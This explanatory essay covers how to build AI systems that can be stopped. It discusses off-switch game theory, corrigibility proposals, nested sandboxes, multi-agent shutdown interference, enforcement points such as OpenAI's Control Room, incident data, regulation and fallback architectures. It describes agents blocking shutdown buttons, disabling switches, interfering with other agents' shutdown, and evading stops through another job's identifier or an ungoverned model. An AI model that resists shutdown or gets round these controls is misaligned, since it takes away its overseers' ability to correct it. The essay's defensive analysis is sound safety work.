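A system that plans ahead might resist being stopped even if it has never been interrupted. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, cites experimental support from agents that were trained to seek novelty in video games and were not told to survive. They avoided dying even when death only sent them back to the start, because the start had become too familiar.

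In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a system would have a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot wants to maximise U but doesn't know what it is. It can act without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

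Suppose the robot believes U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, a reliable person will approve the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

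The gain comes entirely from what the person knows. If a random fault switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The robot has to treat a press of the switch as evidence that the action was bad.

People also make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the person decides wrongly, either by blocking a good action or by approving a bad one. Waiting is now worth

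0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). When p is above one half, the robot should therefore wait only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot acts at once |
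|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

Sometimes a robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, which should not offer the child an off switch. However, the table implies that a system will defer less as it becomes more confident, and its confidence may be misplaced. If a robot believes that p is 99% when it is 60%, it will act at once and achieve 2 on average, whereas waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time would have achieved 5.

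*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) develops this objection with a system that learns what people want by observing them. In one of its games, the system has a faulty reward function 5% of the time, and the fault leads to a loss of 50. The fault therefore causes an average loss of 2.5, while the most anyone can gain is 2. Adding a shutdown option doesn't solve the problem, because the faulty system may ignore the command. Uncertainty protects people only if the system gives some probability to what they actually want. A system that is certain an action is good has a p of 1, and pressing the button will not lower it.

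Other researchers have questioned how the original off-switch game models the person. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that it treats the person as an irrational player and works out the robot's best action only for particular, unrealistic probability distributions. Their version allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Garber and colleagues later let the robot and the person hold different information. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they concluded that private information can lead even a system with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, the office assistant may have read a supplier's email that the finance manager hasn't seen. The assistant then sees the manager as likely to block a genuine payment, which means a high e.

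One response, proposed in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), is to replace reliance on uncertainty with several utility functions in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the system's task can outweigh a loss in a higher-ranked function. These priorities protect a working off switch, among other things. Nayebi counts the switch as working only if the system ends up off when it waits and receives the command. He proves that a system with these priorities would accept correction, but developers would still have to find a training method that instills those priorities.

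### Indifference to being stopped

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced the problem to AI research in 2015 under the name corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people shut it down and correct it. They tried to modify an agent's utility function so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave the same. They used Armstrong's compensation. If continuing to run is worth 10 to an agent and shutdown is worth 0, the designers add 10 to the value of shutdown so that the agent gains nothing by resisting it.

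The main objection is that the agent has nothing to gain by protecting the switch either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the agent as, at best, indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Small changes can upset this indifference. If the switch is slightly in the way of the agent's work, the agent will remove it to save a little time. If the designers set the compensation at 11 when indifference requires 10, the agent will gain from being shut down and may misbehave until people do so.

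### No preference about how long it runs

What the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls the shutdown problem is the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens from when the agent starts until it shuts down. A POST agent prefers a full day with ten completed requests to a full day with nine, but has no preference between a full day with ten and a morning with four.

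Lacking a preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. An agent might be indifferent between a morning with four requests and a full day with ten, and prefer a full day with eleven to a full day with ten. Consistency then requires it to prefer the full day with eleven to the morning with four, which gives it a reason to avoid a stop at noon. An agent with incomplete preferences can prefer eleven requests to ten and still lack a preference between the morning and either full day.

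Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different trajectory lengths. Suppose the manager may halt the office assistant at noon, and the assistant could spend part of the morning blocking the button.

| Choice | Chance of a halt at noon | Requests completed if halted | Requests completed in a full day |
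|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 |
| Block the button | 10% | 3 | 9 |

An ordinary agent that maximises completed requests expects to complete 7 if it leaves the button alone and 8.4 if it blocks it, so it blocks the button. An agent with Neutrality+ compares the two choices separately for each length of day. Leaving the button alone yields 4 requests rather than 3 on the short day and 10 rather than 9 on the long one, so it is better in both cases. The agent gives no weight to the fact that blocking makes a halt less likely.

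By the same reasoning, the agent would block the button if doing so happened to speed up the work, changing the last row to 5 and 11. Neutrality+ rules out accepting a loss to avoid a stop, but it doesn't make the agent value a working button. Designers would need to add that preference separately or make sure that interfering with the button always leaves the agent worse off.

It is also uncertain whether training can produce such preferences in a large model. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward function that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. If an agent always picks the long run, its reward for doing so keeps falling, so it does better by varying its choice at random. The paper applies the method to reinforcement learning agents and to language models. An agent with no preference between run lengths would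 be expected to choose between them at random, but this behaviour is only indirect evidence that a model would leave a real off switch alone during valuable work. Further training that rewards only completed requests could also bring back a preference for longer runs, since longer runs complete more requests.

### Shutdown as the main goal

Conitzer considers making shutdown the system's primary goal and its actual work the secondary one. The system does its work as long as it isn't capable enough to shut itself down, but if it turns out to be more capable than its developers expected, it will reach the switch and turn itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

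The arrangement uses two sandboxes, one inside the other, with a simple and reliable shutdown button in the space between them. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry them is also enough to escape the inner one. They could detect unrestricted web access by setting up a public web page and telling the system that visiting it once leads to shutdown. They could detect skill at manipulating people by setting puzzles about what others are thinking, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating the staff.

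Unlike the off-switch game, the proposal doesn't require people to recognise that a system has become dangerous, or to give up the benefits of running it when it is most useful. It also differs from an ordinary alarm because the system aims to set it off and so has no reason to hide its abilities.

The main difficulty is getting the inner sandbox right. Developers have to anticipate every dangerous ability and provide an exit that is easier to use than that ability. If they overlook one, a system might be able to manipulate people through a chat window but not reach the button, which would give it a reason to manipulate them into shutting it down. Conitzer lists other ways the goal could go wrong. The system might build other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to guarantee success.

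Developers may also fail to instil the goal at all. Conitzer gives the example of a language model whose earlier training taught it to complete every objective it receives. It might put off the shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, perhaps by making major changes in the world. After an unexpected shutdown, the owners may also defeat the purpose of the valve by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system without finding out what happened.

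### Several agents and one decision to stop

Even a good solution for one agent may fail for several. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would each defer to people when acting alone can become impossible to correct as a group because of how they respond to one another.

Competition could cause this. Suppose two agents with the beliefs from the earlier example, for whom acting at once is worth 2 and waiting for a reliable person is worth 6, are competing for a single contract. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning the contract and expects 3. If only one acts at once, it wins the contract and expects 2, while the other gets nothing. If both act at once, each expects 1. An agent therefore does better to wait if it expects its rival to wait (3 rather than 2), and to act if it expects its rival to act (1 rather than 0). If each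 expects the other to act, both may bypass the people in charge, even though both would do better if they waited. Designers can remove the choice by enforcing the stop outside the models, provided it covers both agents.

Financial Express reports that Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 AI models in controlled environments in September 2026 and found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

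## Stopping one part of a running system and restarting it

Even an AI system that doesn't resist being stopped can be hard to stop well. Somebody has to detect the problem and decide to intervene. A mechanism has to enforce that decision and bring the system to a safe state. Operators then have to deal with actions already under way and decide when to restart.

Suppose a fraudulent invoice leads the office assistant to pay a criminal. The payment tool sends the instruction to the bank at 10:00. A monitoring program flags it at 10:01, and the finance manager reads the alert and halts the tool at 10:15. The tool stops within a second, but the bank already has the instruction and carries it out, so the halt prevents only further payments.

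### Four kinds of stop

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), compares stopping an AI agent with stopping an escalator, a process plant or a railway.

The escalator is the simplest case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and stopping is usually safe. People may still fail to press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

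Shutting down a process plant such as a refinery can be dangerous. The plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, so cutting the power may cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff have to shut the plant down in a set order.

On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so drivers, signallers and controllers have to coordinate. On current carriages, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, so the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This only works if the passengers know someone has heard them. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so. Seeing no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

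AI agents, the fourth kind, combine these difficulties. Their work runs across models, tools and cloud services that often belong to different companies, so stopping an agent may require both following a set order and coordinating between companies. Unlike a train, a capable agent may also resist being stopped.

### Detecting a problem and deciding to act

An agent can go wrong through a series of steps that each look sensible, so a monitor that checks one action at a time may miss the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company then added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

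OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low in severity. This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The company had built the monitor in response to failures of this kind, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a new kind.

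Pausing first and deciding afterwards makes sense because people react slowly. In one experiment that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent acts every two seconds, that is about seven seconds' warning. This is too little time for a person to read an alert, understand it and make a sensible decision, but a program can pause the agent and leave the decision to a person.

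eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports an OpenAI estimate that continuous monitoring of this kind adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A rival that monitors less could use that computing power for research.

When a stop has to wait for people, it can take much longer than any stopping mechanism requires. In September 2026, staff stopped an OpenAI research run by hand about two and a half hours after unwanted behaviour was detected. An agent that acts every two seconds would take about 4,500 actions in that time.

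The person who decides also needs the authority to stop the system, and something has to check that authority. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeys every plausible stop command is therefore easy to sabotage. Perez recommends that the check run independently of the agent, which should not be able to judge whether a valid command applies to it.

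### Enforcing the stop

A language model cannot send a payment by itself. It produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account carries it out. Operators can therefore stop an agent, whatever text the model produces, by changing what that program can do, for example by revoking its password. Perez identifies at least six places where operators could halt an agent, and some activity can continue after a halt at any of them.

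| Where the halt takes effect | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The connection to a tool | Company using the agent | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud operator | A new copy of the program on another server |
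| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and the tool requests it has already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying chips and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

Halting a system closer to the point of harm usually blocks more routes to that harm, but it also stops more functions that people want to keep. In case B of the office test, removing the payment tool left a route open through the accounting software. Suspending all automated payments at the bank would close both routes, but it would also stop the payroll.

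### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to its models. OpenAI put the control at the inference engine, the software that runs a model and returns its output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the company's research code is a poor place for a critical safety mechanism because it is decentralised and changes often, while requests for model output pass through a small number of uniform code paths.

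A stop works as follows:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. A job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
2. The code attaches the identifier to every request for model output.
3. Before it fulfils a request, the inference engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run.
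4. If a person or a monitoring program has told Control Room to stop the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request. Engineers call this failing closed. Railways applied the same principle in an 1898 rule that Perez found in the London Transport Museum's library. A driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The drawback of failing closed is that a fault in one service can halt every connected research job at once, including the harmless ones. OpenAI says it designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, which makes such a halt less likely but doesn't rule it out.

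Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a job. To handle the volume of requests, the system stores recent permissions and reuses them for a short time, so a job can continue on an old permission until it expires. In 35 seconds, an agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 more actions, and a job with a hundred such agents could take about 1,700. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

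Even with no delay, the service would stop only the supply of model output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) notes that the job's own code keeps running after the stop. If the job is already running a script the model wrote to delete files one by one, refusing further output will not save the remaining files unless someone also stops the job's code.

The 35 seconds also cover only the last part of the response. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, they begin when the instruction reaches Control Room, after someone or something has noticed the problem and decided to intervene. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours in September working out what was happening and deciding whether to stop it, Control Room would have saved little time. It would help much more if a monitor could send the instruction automatically,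 which the design allows.

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, and CIOL reports that the company has disclosed no independent results for the system under different operating conditions. OpenAI has also not said how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. An outside evaluator would want to test whether an agent could evade a stop by using another job's identifier or getting output from a model that Control Room doesn't govern. Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to Raj, customers use models that run on more centralised infrastructure, which already has its own way to take them down.

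### Leaving the rest in a safe state

A part that people want to stop may be keeping something else safe. Perez gives the example of the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town. Hand brakes and air brakes together held the train, and a running locomotive supplied the air. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive shut down, the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled down the hill and derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

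Software can have the same kind of hidden dependency. Suppose the office assistant's planner keeps suspicious payments on hold by renewing each hold every hour. If an operator halts the planner, the holds will expire and the payments will go out. Designers can avoid this by making each hold last until a person releases it. More generally, before people rely on being able to stop a part, they need to find out what depends on it running.

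### Actions already under way

Halting an agent at any of the six places does not undo what it has already done elsewhere. These effects, which Perez calls the "blind spot" of stopping, include messages, orders, payments and changes to other companies' records. One remedy is to delay the moment when an action becomes irreversible. A bank could hold transfers overnight, a file system could keep deleted files recoverable, and an email program could hold messages before sending them.

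How long the hold needs to be depends on the whole stop. Let d be the time it takes to detect the problem, c the time to decide and e the time to enforce the decision. A hold of length h allows the operator to cancel the action only if

d + c + e < h.

Detecting the fraudulent payment took one minute, and deciding to stop it took fourteen. Allowing 35 seconds for enforcement, the total is 15 minutes and 35 seconds. A ten-minute hold would have been too short, but a one-hour hold would have saved the money. If the decision takes two and a half hours, as the stop did in September, even a one-hour hold is too short. The halt also has to cancel the held action, not just prevent new ones, or the bank will release the payment when the hold ends.

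A hold can itself be dangerous, for instance when a hospital needs an urgent order to go through. Perez would therefore require holds only for actions whose potential harm justifies the delay. He also recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them. After the halt, the manager needs a reliable list of what the agent did, and an agent that can edit its own log may leave a misleading one.

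### The June 2026 withdrawal

A stop can also halt far more than anyone wanted. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 used classifiers, programs that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted.

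An operator can stop one part of a system without stopping the rest only if it has already built a way to separate them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could separate risky requests from ordinary ones, and approved organisations from the public, but it had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

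The decision was also in dispute. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic was technically able to stop the models, but there was no agreement on what evidence should justify stopping them or who should judge that evidence.

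The repair was much more modular than the stop. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, replacing a part that filtered requests to the model without replacing the model itself. Access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. This is an example of repairing one part separately, although blocking one bypass doesn't show that there are no others.

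### Deciding when to restart

Restarting from a checkpoint brings back the conditions that made the stop necessary, unless someone changes them. If the manager restores the office assistant to its state at 9:55 but leaves the fraudulent invoice in the folder, the assistant may pay it again. The operator therefore has to find the cause, fix it and check the fix before restoring full access.

Aviation has a formal procedure for stopping part of a running system and restarting it. After two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before investigators had established the cause. It let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, which was the safest way to stop them. It lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft could fly again only after the airline had proved that it had made the corrections required to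 remove the danger.

AI companies have begun to do something similar voluntarily. OpenAI built new evaluations and added the monitor before restoring only limited access to its long-running model. OpenAI wanted to use the model and also decided what proof was sufficient.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied how often stops happen, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm from AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents, and he used 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the remaining 1,400, and Perez resolved their disagreements under a procedure he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

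In 972 of these, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol, the study recorded no stop, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

Of the 241 incidents that involved a stop, only 32 involved an automatic technical cut-off. In the other 209, a company, regulator, court or infrastructure provider intervened. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available in 340, but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the technology or the legal authority to use or require it was missing. The study found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

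| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an output or a simple reaction | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Acts over many steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The type of harm made a similar difference. Authority was missing in 83% to 92% of cases of informational, social or economic harm, but in 20% of cases of physical harm. A law that gives someone the power to stop a deepfake service may therefore help immediately, but the same power over a delivery robot may achieve little until engineers build a way to stop the robot in time.

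The finding for agents rests on only 35 cases, shown in the table's last row. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents, so they provide little evidence about an office assistant. People stopped agents more often than other systems, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for the simplest tools, but the models' judgements of how autonomous a system was were among the least reliable in the study.

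The database contains reported failures, so it will seldom include a stop that quietly prevented harm, and the 80% figure does not estimate how often stops fail overall. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on whether and how a stop had occurred, but in only about 60% on whether one had been feasible. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed five.

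The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on it, and it depends heavily on his rule that harm from deepfakes and similar content counts as a gap in the law. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that platforms cannot reliably screen such content would classify many of those cases as missing technology. The study's categories also record who or what stopped a system, but not whether the stop applied to one part or the whole, so the results cannot show whether a modular design would have helped.

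### What the rules require

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a scientific consensus statement with no legal force, lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, along with others such as giving an agent only the access it needs and keeping records that people can audit. It also makes real-time monitoring and intervention a research priority. Bengio and colleagues say that no single actor can make agents reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, users and cloud providers. They add that the practices behind some principles are much less mature than those behind others, especially for systems of several agents.

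Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks for AI and found that only seven contained any kind of binding requirement to stop. Three of those seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is in operation.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The requirement does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

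The article requires less than the Singapore Consensus, whose definition of interruptibility includes reversing an agent's actions. If the office assistant counted as high-risk, a payment tool that halts cleanly might satisfy the EU rule even if nobody could reverse the payment. The Act does not define a safe state, and Perez criticises it for not specifying who may order a halt, on what evidence, and when the system may restart. A separate provision requires organisations using a high-risk system to suspend it when there is reason to think it presents a risk, but no public authority can order anyone to press the stop button.

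In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give a public authority that power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Congress had not enacted it by early October. Developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

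The bill would require developers to preserve a stopped model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators find the cause. But like the EU rule, it sets no conditions for restarting and no order for applying its measures. The secretary would have to consider requiring AI-dependent operations to be able to switch to a backup system or an earlier version, so that a hospital or water company could keep working after the stop.

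## What safety engineering shows about fallback and replacement

A backup system helps only if it takes over while it can still prevent harm. Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for machines such as aircraft and robots. One of their main solutions is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in 1994 to let engineers test complicated new controllers on dangerous equipment.

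### The Simplex architecture

The design pairs a capable controller that nobody has verified with a simple one that engineers understand well enough to trust. A monitor watches the machine and operates a switch between the two. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The capable controller proposes a command.
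3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety.
4. If it could, the switch passes on the capable controller's command. If the machine is about to leave the recoverable states, the switch passes on the simple controller's command instead.
5. Once the machine is well clear of danger, the capable controller takes over again.

The safety argument depends only on the simple controller, the monitor and the switch, so engineers can replace the capable controller with a newer one without redoing the argument.

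The difficult step is the third. The states from which the simple controller will succeed rarely have an exact formula, so engineers fit a simpler shape inside them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, use an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that contains every state x for which

xᵀPx < 1.

Here x lists the measurements that describe the machine, relative to its balance point, and P is a table of weights for combining them. The result is an index of instability that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

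Suppose a pole leans θ degrees from the vertical and is tipping at ω degrees per second, and the index is (θ/10)² + (ω/50)². At 6 degrees and 30 degrees per second, the index is 0.72, so the capable controller may stay in control. At 8 degrees and 40 degrees per second, it is 1.28, and the simple controller may no longer be able to stop the pole from falling. A monitor with separate limits of 10 degrees and 50 degrees per second would have missed this danger because each measurement is within its limit.

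Checking the current state can also be too late, because the next command may put the machine beyond recovery. The monitor should therefore check the state that the command would produce. Suppose a company could survive losing $50,000 in a day, its office assistant has already sent $45,000, and the planner requests another $8,000. The monitor has to add the request to the total before checking it against the limit, or it will allow the payment and detect the problem only at $53,000.

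### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built the architecture on a single chip. They divided the chip into two sides using a hypervisor, a program that lets separate operating systems share a processor while keeping them apart. A neural network ran on the untrusted side, while the monitor and the simple controller ran on the safe side, which alone could command the motors. The hypervisor can also shut down a side that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted copy of it, but the experiments didn't test that kind of replacement.

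In the first experiment, a motor had to keep a pole upright at the end of a rotating arm. The network, which had only 769 parameters, controlled the motor every 4 milliseconds, and the monitor checked the state every 2. The monitor switched to the simple controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, which stopped the two controllers from swapping back and forth. After a strong push, the network drove the pole towards instability, and the monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pole before the network resumed. The slowest of 10,000 exchanges between the two sides took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the limit of 4.

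The monitor did not predict the next state, although Nesti and colleagues say a guarantee of stability requires that prediction. They left it out because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid lay well inside the true recoverable region, and they never saw the omission cause a failure. They also simulated the simple controller from points on the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the physical parameters by 5%, and it did not fail from any of them. This is good evidence that the boundary was in the right place, but not a proof.

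The second experiment used a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. The monitor used a laser to measure the distance to obstacles and applied a different rule in each of three distance zones. It capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. The researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in its path, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover completed the course without a collision.

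The protection at the rover's sides, however, depended on a speed limit in the network, the part that the design was supposed not to trust. The researchers kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They justified the small zones partly on the grounds that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that limit, though the rover still got through. The paper also describes individual runs and gives no failure rate over many, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail.

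### Layers that survive the loss of the layers above

In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed a different arrangement, the subsumption architecture, which builds a robot's behaviour in layers that each connect sensors to motors. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and a third picks distant places to explore. A higher layer can read the signals in the layers below and replace some of them for a short time, but the lower layers work without it. If the exploring layer crashes, its replacement signals expire and the robot goes back to wandering while avoiding obstacles.

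Subsumption works well when a higher layer goes silent. It gives less protection when a higher layer keeps sending bad commands, because those commands override the layers below and nothing checks whether they should. Simplex reverses the priority, so the simple controller can always overrule the capable one.

### Guardrails for robots that follow instructions

A robot that takes spoken instructions can do harm that can't be detected from its speed and position, such as leaving a soft toy on a hot stove. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two gates for robots controlled by large general-purpose models. A decision gate examines each plan and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate then limits the motor commands, as a Simplex monitor does. A separate monitoring layer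 gives both gates risk estimates, and no command can reach the motors without passing through the gates.

In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot in mid-movement with the pan in its grip, which is not a safe state, although standing still is safe for the rover in the corridor. The proposed system keeps the robot 1 metre from the child, rather than the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision, slows it down, and lets it put the pan somewhere farther away.

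Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that training a model to behave safely isn't enough, because nothing outside the model can block an unsafe action when the training fails. Some developers of self-driving cars have nevertheless moved towards systems that they train end to end. Kim, Chen and colleagues argue persuasively that a single safeguard leaves gaps, because an action gate can't recognise a bad plan and a decision gate can't catch a wheel that slips. But their examples are imagined scenarios, so they don't show that using both gates would close the gaps. The decision gate is the weaker of the two, because judging a plan may take a large model, which may be slow and may have learned from the same data as the model it is checking.

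### How many modules it takes to outvote a faulty one

Engineers can also run several modules on the same job and act on the answer that most of them give. If a reliable voter collects the answers, 2f + 1 modules can outvote f faulty ones, so three are enough for one fault. If the modules have to agree by exchanging messages, they need at least 3f + 1, because a faulty module can send "brake" to one module and "continue" to another. Computer scientists call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault.

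The number follows from two requirements. The system can't wait for every module, because the f faulty ones may never answer, so 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 modules must be enough to decide. And any two groups of that size must have an honest module in common, or they could reach different decisions. Two such groups overlap in at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

modules, and at most f of those are faulty. With one fault, this means four modules and groups of three, which always share at least two members.

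deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose the same rule for AI. They point to the Space Shuttle, which ran four flight computers together and kept a fifth, independent one as a backup. They would give several different AI models the same input and carry out an action only if enough of them agree. This works best when the answers are easy to compare. Four models can vote on whether to pay an invoice, but four good replies to a customer will all be worded differently, so the designer first has to reduce each reply to something that the models can vote on.

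In one of their examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. A majority vote is a poor rule here because it treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, when braking for a bag only delays the car by a few seconds. Under the earlier rule of stopping when the probability of harm exceeds C/H, one dissenting module may well be reason enough to brake.

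Some older systems already stop when their programs disagree. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs gave different results, the signals turned red. Two programs were enough because a red signal was safe, so the system didn't have to determine which program was right.

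### Voting and shared failures

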